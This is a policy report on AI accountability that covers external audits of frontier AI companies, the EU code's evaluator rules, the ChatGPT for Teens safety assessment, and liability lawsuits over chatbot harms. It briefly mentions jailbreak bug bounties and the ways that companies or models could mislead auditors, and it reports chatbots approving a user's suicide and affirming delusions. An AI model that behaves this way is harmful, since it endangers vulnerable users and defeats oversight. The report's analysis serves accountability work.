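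A high score on the index means that a company discloses a lot, but its products may still be unsafe. A provider could gain points for disclosing a very high error rate. The index is most useful for finding out what a company won't disclose. Amazon, Google and OpenAI, for example, got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design.

### What an auditor would examine

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private. For example, publishing details of how a filter detects questions about weapons would help people evade it. An auditor can still check a company's claims by examining confidential material and publishing a conclusion, as accountants do with company finances.

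In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies with the most capable models. Auditors would check a company's claims about itself and judge its conduct against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as wrong medical advice, the security of models and users' data, and social harms such as emotional dependence.

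The proposal's most important feature is that auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen:

- The auditor tests the main chatbot, while a version with fewer safeguards runs inside the company or at a large customer.
- The company loosens a filter a week after the audit.
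- The model refuses dangerous requests in a chat but carries them out when someone connects it to other software.
- The public product is secure, but a thief can copy the model from a research server.

Auditors would look at how the company makes decisions and how it uses its computing hardware, which could reveal a model it hasn't disclosed. They would interview staff to learn whether people follow the written procedures. Their findings would expire when the product changed enough to undermine them.

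Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which describe how far readers can trust an audit. The costs they give are their own very rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor may miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Anything the company hides or misstates | $300,000–600,000 |
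| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings; versions without safeguards; records of computing use, incidents and decisions; staff in several departments | Faults in areas the auditor didn't sample; determined concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years | Every model, the training data, and any process or employee | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
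| 4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Methods of cheating that nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

In the dosage example, an auditor at level 1 could ask the model new questions and read the company's account of its own test. At level 2, the auditor could rerun a sample of the company's tests and confirm that customers get the same model the company tested. The auditor would probably need level 3 to find a test that the company had deliberately hidden. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour would suit a level 2 audit, since an auditor could check the graders against real conversations that outsiders can't see.

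Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every company near the frontier and level 2 soon for the leaders. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible when they wrote. At the prices they give, even a level 2 audit would be a trivial expense for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The shortage of qualified auditors and the lack of agreed auditing standards are more serious obstacles.

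### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a client has a reason to please it. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed what can happen when auditors earn much of their income from a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues support a rule that an auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result, but that rule doesn't remove the auditor's hope of being hired again.

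They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, separate auditing from consulting, and make people wait before moving between the auditor and the company. Standard contracts would stop a company from choosing the auditor with the most lenient terms. A supervisory body would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation, as America's accounting oversight board has done since the Enron scandal.

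In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of its auditor's income counts as a threat to the auditor's independence, but this safeguard may not transfer to AI. An auditor with equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 per cent and eleven to stay below 10. There may not be eleven frontier AI companies, so an auditor specialising in them would need other kinds of work. Alternatively, someone other than the audited company could pay, for example through an industry levy that a public body distributes. Brundage and colleagues would require outside payment from level 3 upwards and wanted progress on new payment models by the end of 2026.

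Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to question how much auditing they recommend, but the independence rules they propose would restrict their own employers.

### The audits so far

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary customers. Government institutes in Britain and the United States had tested some models before release and found faults that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits.

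In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Employee-like access might support a level 2 audit, but that also depends on how long METR stays and what it checks.

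OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but objected that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Outsiders can make this criticism only because Altman stated the promise publicly and precisely.

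Six companies, including Google and Meta, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The agreement follows a White House accord that, as Anthropic describes it, lets companies use either "auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could hire someone to test one model without ever letting them examine its records.

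The choice of auditor is in dispute. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI safety. Such ties don't make a finding wrong, but they are another reason for auditors to disclose their funding and for companies to use more than one auditor.

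### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further on outside evaluation than the American accord. Providers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators assess those models for systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises two exceptions. A provider can skip outside evaluation if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could become an easy excuse while evaluators are scarce, so a provider that uses it should publish whom it asked and what terms it offered.

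Under the code, evaluators may also need access to the model's reasoning, its internal calculations and a version with as few safeguards as possible, depending on the test. An evaluator who can test only the finished product may learn that a filter works but not what the model would do if someone got past the filter.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties also apply to providers that don't sign, and they must show the Commission how else they meet those duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The code's evaluators examine systemic risks, so they may never examine a chatbot's ordinary errors, such as those about painkillers.

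### Researchers without a contract

Many outside tests come from academics, journalists and campaigners whom no company has hired. They can choose their own questions and publish without permission, but they risk breaching providers' terms, which usually forbid attempts to get round safeguards. Even testing protections for teenagers means posing as a teenager, which a company could treat as a breach.

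The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. A company can still sue a researcher or close their account. It is unclear whether "security research" includes testing a chatbot for bias or bad medical advice.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who follow certain rules. The EU code contains one for independent evaluators whom signatories give access to a model after its release. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators don't disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. Evaluators must follow the provider's procedure for reporting flaws, but the provider can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. Researchers who test without such an arrangement still depend on each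 company's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to protect good-faith research more widely, if researchers follow established practice.

A researcher who finds a flaw needs somewhere to report it. Software companies have long had addresses for reporting security holes, but a chatbot that encourages self-harm isn't a security hole in the usual sense. A provider's reporting channel should therefore accept reports of any harmful behaviour and give a date by which someone will reply. The researcher should supply the prompts, the test date, the model version and the number of attempts, since rare faults are hard to reproduce. If the same prompt gets past the safeguards on several companies' models, someone has to tell all of those companies before the prompt becomes public.

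Some providers pay for such reports through bug bounties. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could make its ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous questions about biology. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy is sensible for a prompt that elicits advice on biological weapons, but for ordinary faults it would let a company pay researchers to keep quiet. Bounties also favour flaws that someone can demonstrate in a single conversation over those that take hundreds of prompts to show, such as a chatbot mentioning a crisis line less often than it used to.

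### The ChatGPT for Teens rating

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. The company promised to alert parents to dangerous conversations, add a study mode that parents could schedule, and reduce talk that makes the chatbot sound like a friend. In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

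The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains how the group's testers reached that rating. They had tested teenagers' accounts in July and early August, so they ran the same prompts again after the launch, more than 4,000 in total. Before scoring the mental-health answers, three psychiatrists picked out 201 prompts that called for a crisis line, a professional or another source of help.

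| Share of the 201 answers that: | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any of these resources | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77 to 74 per cent is only about six answers and could easily be chance. The drop in crisis lines is about 20 answers, which is less likely to be chance. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the comparison can't prove that the new teen settings caused the drop. The testers also did not measure how often their scorers agreed. But regardless of the comparison, the chatbot tested after launch failed to offer help in about a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists wanted it to.

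To test the alerts, the group created more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's. Testers posed as four teenagers in crisis and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. In the longer tests, which ran for weeks, parents received four alerts in total.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for self-harm, and the psychiatrists judged much of its advice sound.

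OpenAI rejected the findings. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports its other answers. Some of these objections are stronger than others:

| Finding | OpenAI's reply | How well the reply answers it |
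|---|---|---|
| No alerts from new accounts | Linked accounts need about three hours before alerts work | Partly. Some accounts had been linked for longer, but the testers did not say how many |
| An adult account stayed in adult mode after the user claimed to be 13 | Age prediction can take up to two weeks | Well. The test lasted seven days |
| Teenagers can leave study mode during hours set by a parent | This is deliberate | It concedes the fact. The dispute is over what parents would expect |
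| Fewer answers name a crisis line | OpenAI's larger data show more crisis resources reaching under-18s | Poorly, without the share of conversations that needed one |

The assessment found the three-hour delay, which OpenAI added to its help page only after reading a draft. Until then, a parent could have linked an account and wrongly believed that the alerts were on. The assessment also found that the alerts for eating disorders, which OpenAI announced in August, did not start until 10 September.

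Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, though the funding evidently didn't lead to a good rating in this case. As an advocacy group, it also has a reason to prefer an alarming verdict, and its demand to remove all teenagers from ChatGPT rests on a judgement about acceptable risk as well as the test results. Its argument would be much stronger if it published how many accounts had been linked for over three hours and still produced no alert. OpenAI could settle the matter by releasing the share of explicit crisis conversations that lead to an alert, and how long each alert takes.

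### Is disclosure without consequences just publicity?

Critics of voluntary disclosure can cite most of the evidence above. Companies stopped reporting their environmental impact without consequence, and most of the companies Stanford's researchers contacted declined to take part in the index. OpenAI was free to dispute the teen rating and carry on. A company can also gain a reputation for openness by publishing a long system card full of favourable results. By Bovens's definition, such disclosures and ratings amount to accountability only if some forum can demand answers and impose consequences.

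Disclosure gives courts and regulators evidence they need to use their powers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company's statements about safety misled the public, a claim the state could not make if the company had said nothing about safety. The state's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and lets the attorney general seek penalties for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The European Commission can use an outside evaluation to decide which provider's records to demand. An audit may also help a court judge whether a company took reasonable care.

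Buyers can impose consequences too. Stanford CRFM found that companies selling mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more than those selling to consumers. Only four companies sold mainly to businesses, and IBM's score of 95 raises their average, but the pattern fits what developers told Reuel and colleagues, which is that they report what helps sell the product. Unlike a parent, who can only accept the terms or keep a child off the service, a bank can refuse to sign a contract until it sees the test results.

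Outsiders can check a provider's disclosure only if it is specific enough to be wrong. A regulator can test the claim "we alert a linked parent within an hour" but not "we take teen safety seriously." A school district that buys chatbots for its pupils could require a specific promise about alerts, have someone test it on accounts linked for at least a day, and withhold payment if the alerts don't arrive.

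## Who is liable when a deployed model causes harm

When a chatbot fails a teenager in crisis, the family usually has to sue to get compensation, mostly under law that is older than language models. No jury is known to have decided yet whether a provider must pay for a death or physical injury. Judges have mainly ruled on which claims may go forward, and the company in the best-known of those rulings has since settled and gone bankrupt.

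### What an injured person must prove

In the pharmacy case, the family of the girl who received ten times the right dose could sue the pharmacy, the model's provider or both. The two main routes in American law are negligence, which concerns how a company behaved, and product liability, which concerns the safety of what it sold. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* describes courts increasingly allowing product liability claims over apps and chatbots as well as physical goods.

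| Claim | What the family must prove | What they might argue |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the injury | A careful provider would have tested children's doses before launch |
| Defective design | The product's design was unsafe and caused the injury | The chatbot should have asked for the syrup's strength before naming a dose |
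| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of the risk, gave no adequate warning, and a warning would have prevented the injury | The father would have rung a pharmacist if the app had mentioned dosage errors |

The family has to show that each element is more likely than not.

States define a defective design differently, and California has two tests. The first treats a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine*, a leading case against OpenAI, use this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The second requires the company to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury. This second test may suit language models better, because few consumers know how safe to expect a chatbot to be, and the company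 has the results from testing the model. Many other states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, such as a more careful version of the model.

Lawyers often call product liability "strict" because the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. In design and warning cases, it differs less from negligence than the name suggests, because courts still ask what the company could have done and at what cost.

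### The Hand formula

In negligence cases, courts ask what a reasonable company would have done. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss.

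Suppose a safeguard costs a provider $2 million a year and would prevent two deaths, each valued at $10 million, close to the figures American agencies use for safety rules. The burden is $2 million and the expected loss is $20 million, so a careful firm would adopt the safeguard. It would still be worth adopting if the provider thought it had only a one-in-five chance of working, because the expected saving would be $4 million.

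The burden includes the filter's cost to other users. If the filter also blocked 9 million harmless requests a year, and each refusal cost the user $2 in time and trouble, the burden would rise to $20 million and the two sides would be equal. A provider that wants to defend leaving out a filter therefore needs to have measured how many harmless requests it would block.

The formula applies to each extra precaution separately. Suppose one death a year remains after the first safeguard, and preventing it would cost another $15 million. That is more than $10 million, so the provider isn't negligent if it stops there, and the family of the person who dies receives nothing.

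### When a person acts after talking to a model

A claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the company's fault, and that the two are connected closely enough for the law to hold the company responsible. This is fairly easy in the pharmacy case, because the father gave the dose that the chatbot stated. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a similar claim from October 2026, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. They would still have to prove that she followed the schedule and that doing so killed her.

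Suicide and violence are harder to attribute to a chatbot. The person may have been ill for years, other people may have influenced them, and they made their own decision. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation, except when an institution such as a hospital or prison had custody of the person.

Statistics can't fill this gap unless the effect is large. Suppose a chatbot raises the yearly risk of suicide in some group from 10 to 15 in 100,000. If *R* is the new risk divided by the old one, the chance that the chatbot caused any particular death in the group is:

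*probability of causation = (R − 1) ÷ R*

Here *R* is 1.5 and the probability is 33 per cent. A claimant needs more than 50 per cent, so none of the 15 families could win on the statistics alone, although the chatbot caused five of the deaths. If the risk had tripled, the probability would be 67 per cent and every family could win, including the one-third whose relatives would have died anyway. Some American courts have used this reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals.

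Chat logs can provide more persuasive evidence about one person than statistics can. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* reports that when Zane Shamblin, aged 23, told ChatGPT it was time to end his life, it replied with an approving farewell. His family must still show what difference a safer reply would probably have made, though in California they need only show that the chatbot was a substantial factor in his death, not the sole cause.

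### The *Garcia* ruling

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. He became attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. The founders had previously worked at Google, which also supplied the company's computing.

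In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants tried to have the case dismissed, but Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all the claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the law would then give the claimant a remedy, so the ruling doesn't establish that the app caused Sewell's death.

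| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Yes, for claims about its design | The alleged defects included missing age checks and chatbots with human mannerisms |
| Did the company owe Sewell a duty of care? | Yes | By releasing the app it created a foreseeable risk that it was able to control |
| Can Garcia claim for failure to warn? | Yes | She said she would have stopped him using the app if she had known its dangers |
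| Can she sue Google? | Yes | Google allegedly contributed technology, tailored its computing services to the company and knew of the risk |
| Can she claim for deliberate infliction of emotional distress? | No | There was no physical contact, and the conduct was not directed at her |

Garcia could not show that the company owed her son a duty of care through a special relationship, because it never had custody of him. Conway instead based the duty on a general Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions. That makes the ruling useful to people who had no confidential relationship with a chatbot company. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, courts are considering the separate question of whether a provider must warn others about a user's plans.

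The product ruling covers the app's design but not the "ideas or expressions" within it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the ruling as extending to chatbots an approach that courts developed for social media, where they consider features such as endless scrolling one by one. The law professor Eric Goldman rejects the distinction between design and expression in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it communicates. His argument is persuasive for human mannerisms, which consist largely of words, but less so for age checks or an abuse-reporting button, which a company can add without changing what the chatbot writes.

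Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the Constitution forbade the government from requiring them online. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites. The prohibition is no longer as absolute as he described, though the decision doesn't settle what a state can require of chatbots.

Under the ruling, a component maker is liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in fitting the component into a product that became defective as a result. Publishing similar technology for anyone to use would not have been enough. This is narrower than the liability he also worries about, where anyone who supplies a model for someone else's product might become liable for whatever goes wrong. In the pharmacy case, the provider would be at risk if its model generally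 confused syrup strengths, but much less so if the pharmacy had loaded the wrong leaflet.

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that *Garcia* settled before the court reached the merits. Settling spares families years of litigation, but it also meant that Character Technologies never had to explain in open court how it designed the app. No appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

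### When a provider's tests become evidence

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, a claim that requires Google to have actually known of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. She alleged that Character.AI is built on an earlier chatbot model whose dangers Google's researchers had reported, and which Google had refused to release in 2021 because of its safety and fairness policies. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

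Goldman points out that the judge had not yet seen what either company did to fix the problems after 2021. A full record might have shown that the companies believed they had solved the problems. A provider should therefore keep evidence of each fix with the test result that prompted it.

A bad test result can help a claimant show that the harm was foreseeable, that the company had something to warn about, and sometimes that it consciously disregarded people's safety, which allows a court to award punitive damages. In 1981 a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the fuel tank of its Pinto car. Crash tests had revealed the danger, and the court found that Ford had put off inexpensive repairs after weighing lives against profits. The Hand formula itself involves such a comparison, but Ford's was hard to defend because the repairs were cheap.

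This gives companies a reason not to look for faults. A provider that tests its model on dosage questions and finds 2 per cent of the answers wrong has created evidence that the other side's lawyers can use, which it could have avoided by not running the test. Ignorance is a defence to aiding and abetting, but usually not to negligence, because a company is judged on what it should have known. Failing to run a test that its competitors run is evidence of carelessness. In a claim for defective design, the company's knowledge may hardly matter.

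A company faces the greatest legal risk when it finds a fault and doesn't fix it. Federal courts don't let claimants use a later repair as proof that the product was defective or the company careless, but California's own rule doesn't protect repairs in strict product-liability cases. Many courts will also admit the internal investigation that led to the repair, so companies still have some reason not to test, though how much this affects AI companies is unknown. A law that required the tests would remove most of that reason, since a company could no longer avoid creating the evidence by not testing.

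### Defences

**Free speech.** Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment bars every claim because users have a right to receive its chatbots' output. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the conservative think tank AEI, quotes the company as arguing that courts have consistently dismissed such suits against media companies, even over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. The defendants had compared chatbots to video games without explaining what makes the output expressive. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question, from a social-media case, whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform uses a language model to determine what to remove.

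FIRE, a free-speech organisation, objected that the decision breaks with a tradition of protecting new media. FIRE is probably right that chatbot output deserves some protection, since a law forbidding chatbots to criticise the governor would plainly restrict what people can read. But this protection wouldn't defeat every claim, because a missing age check or a false statement that a chatbot is a licensed therapist raises different legal questions from an unpopular opinion.

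Section 230 protects online services only for information that someone else provided, and anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information counts as a provider. The defence therefore looks weak when a model composed the answer, and stronger when it only repeated a web page. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots, but the *Garcia* ruling doesn't address it.

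Terms of use bind only people who agreed to them, and children can usually cancel their contracts. Garcia cancelled any that her son had entered into. Warnings are a better defense against claims by adults. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host, over ChatGPT output that falsely accused him of embezzlement. The journalist who received the output had been warned that ChatGPT could be wrong, and didn't believe the accusation. OpenAI won on the merits, but the case concerned harm to reputation, not physical injury. A general warning would help the pharmacy less, because its app invites questions about doses.

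**The user's own act.** In *Raine*, OpenAI says the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Companies generally have to plan for misuse they can foresee. OpenAI can hardly call such conversations unforeseeable today, because it has estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning, though it made those estimates after the boy's death. Even a weak defence of this kind can reduce what a company pays, because juries may divide the blame. Since 2023, Florida has generally barred negligence claims by anyone more than half at fault.

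In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars this defense by statute. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame another company. The law does not resolve the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many parties contributed to the harm.

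### *Raine* and the other suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that no one intervened. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both figures could be right, and a jury would need the full conversations to interpret them.

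A California court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought together *Raine* and other suits in February 2026 so that one judge in San Francisco can manage them. The cases remain separate, and each claimant still has to prove what happened to a particular person. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Only two involve minors, so a law that protected only children would not cover most of these claimants. Mondaq notes that the court in *Raine* has not resolved duty, defect or causation.

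In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents claimants, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI. One is for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and two are for people who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. The lawyers say Habib had no history of mental illness. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that something else caused his death.

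The killing of Suzanne Adams raises the question of whether providers are liable for harm to bystanders. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. The bank handling her estate alleges that ChatGPT accepted "every seed" of his delusional thinking and built on it, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI can't easily argue that Adams misused the product or agreed to the terms of her son's account. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a second suit over the deaths, in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he found the state cases would not resolve all the claims in the federal suit. State and federal courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

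Courts can also act before an injury. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco judge that she was in immediate danger from a former boyfriend who had used ChatGPT to harass her. Within a week of her lawsuit, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Such an order helps someone facing a threat more than damages years later would, though it can't stop the man from using another chatbot.

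### Florida and the other states

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Stan reports that the complaint describes ChatGPT as a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide, and that it seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Executives aren't liable for everything their companies do, so the state will probably have to connect him to particular decisions.

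Eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain large identical passages. California sued in November over the Hugging Face break-in and other matters. Oregon's suit, announced around the same time, seeks at least $2 billion for its residents (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026), which works out to about $470 per person.

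States have an advantage over families because most consumer-protection laws let them win penalties for misleading statements without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death. As in California's suit, the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Florida's law on deceptive practices normally allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so a penalty of $1 billion would require at least 100,000 violations. The money may go to the state rather than to the people who were hurt.

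Stan compares these suits to those against tobacco companies, which ended in settlements worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that social media companies have already lost verdicts totalling $375 million. The tobacco comparison is weaker on causation, because by the 1990s states had decades of studies linking smoking to disease, and nobody has comparable data on chatbots.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

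The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems accessed over the internet. Someone who proves that a defect caused an injury doesn't have to prove carelessness.

The directive also makes those things easier to prove. A claim over the overdose might go as follows:

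1. The family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, such as a screenshot and the hospital's notes.
2. The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its dosage tests, while protecting trade secrets.
3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or malfunctioned obviously in ordinary use.
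4. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the injury is typical of such a defect.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. If the pharmacy built the chatbot and the model contributed to the defect, the family can claim the full amount from either company, and neither can exclude liability in its terms. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the company owes, although the injured person's own fault can.

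The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover someone who only loses money on bad financial advice. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Companies can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence.

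The preamble to the directive adds that information is not a product, so a reader can't use these rules to sue over the contents of an e-book. Providers may argue that a chatbot's answer is information too, and claimants will reply that the defect is in the software that produced it. European courts will therefore have to consider a version of the distinction that Goldman attacks in *Garcia*.

These rules don't apply to harm outside the directive's list, such as discrimination. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier to bring, but withdrew it in 2025.

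### Four competing rules

The Hand example shows how different liability rules would affect a provider. Without safeguards, its model causes three deaths a year, each valued at $10 million. The first safeguard costs $2 million and prevents two of them, and the second costs $15 million and prevents the third. Suppose every family sues and receives whatever the rule allows, and that an audit costs $1 million. The provider's yearly costs would be:

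| Rule | No safeguard | First only | Both | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $30m | $12m | $17m | First only |
| Negligence | $20m | $2m | $17m | First only |
| Protection for passing an audit that ignores both safeguards | $1m | $3m | $18m | None |
| Strict liability with a limit of $500,000 per death | $1.5m | $2.5m | $17m | None |

Strict liability and negligence lead to the same precautions here. The provider pays for the death those precautions don't prevent if the rule is strict liability, and the family pays if the rule is negligence.

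**Strict liability** is attractive because the company that profits from a product pays for all the harm the product does. The price then reflects that harm, and a provider may withdraw a feature that earns $5 million a year but causes injuries costing $10 million. Under negligence, the provider could keep the feature once it had taken reasonable care. But strict liability would make a provider pay for every suicide its chatbot caused without crediting it for those the chatbot prevented. If the chatbot prevented five suicides for each one it caused, strict liability could drive a product that saved lives off the market.

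**Negligence with a statutory duty of care** would mean claimants no longer have to establish that the provider owed them a duty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes such a duty for chatbots used by minors, with compulsory safety evaluations and published results. The group says these requirements would probably have led OpenAI to catch ChatGPT for Teens' failure to recommend help reliably. That depends on the evaluation, because a weak one would have missed the failure and helped OpenAI argue that it had taken care.

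**Protection for firms that pass an audit** would give them legal certainty, which matters most to small companies that can't afford years of litigation. It would also reward them for letting outsiders examine their work. California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against personal injury suits, but it did not become law. A company might do nothing for safety beyond passing the audit, and the table shows what happens when an auditor overlooks the safeguard that matters. A better version would let courts presume that an audited company took reasonable care, allow claimants to prove otherwise, and remove the presumption from a company that hid anything from its auditor.

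**Liability limits** make most sense where one accident could ruin any company. The United States has limited the liability of nuclear power operators since 1957. In exchange, operators must buy insurance and contribute to a common fund after an accident. The insurance and the fund together now provide more than $16 billion, so victims may receive more this way than from an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company. Goldman fears that lawsuits could destroy the AI industry, and a limit would prevent that. Without compulsory insurance, however, a limit mainly shifts the cost to injured people.

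For ordinary chatbots, the strongest case is for the statutory duty of care. It can require tests that companies might otherwise avoid, without making providers liable for every harm their useful products cause. Strict liability is more suitable when an agent injures outsiders, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Those outsiders didn't benefit from the agent and couldn't supervise it, while its developer could do both.

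### When the company can't pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs. Lawsuits were therefore probably one of several causes.

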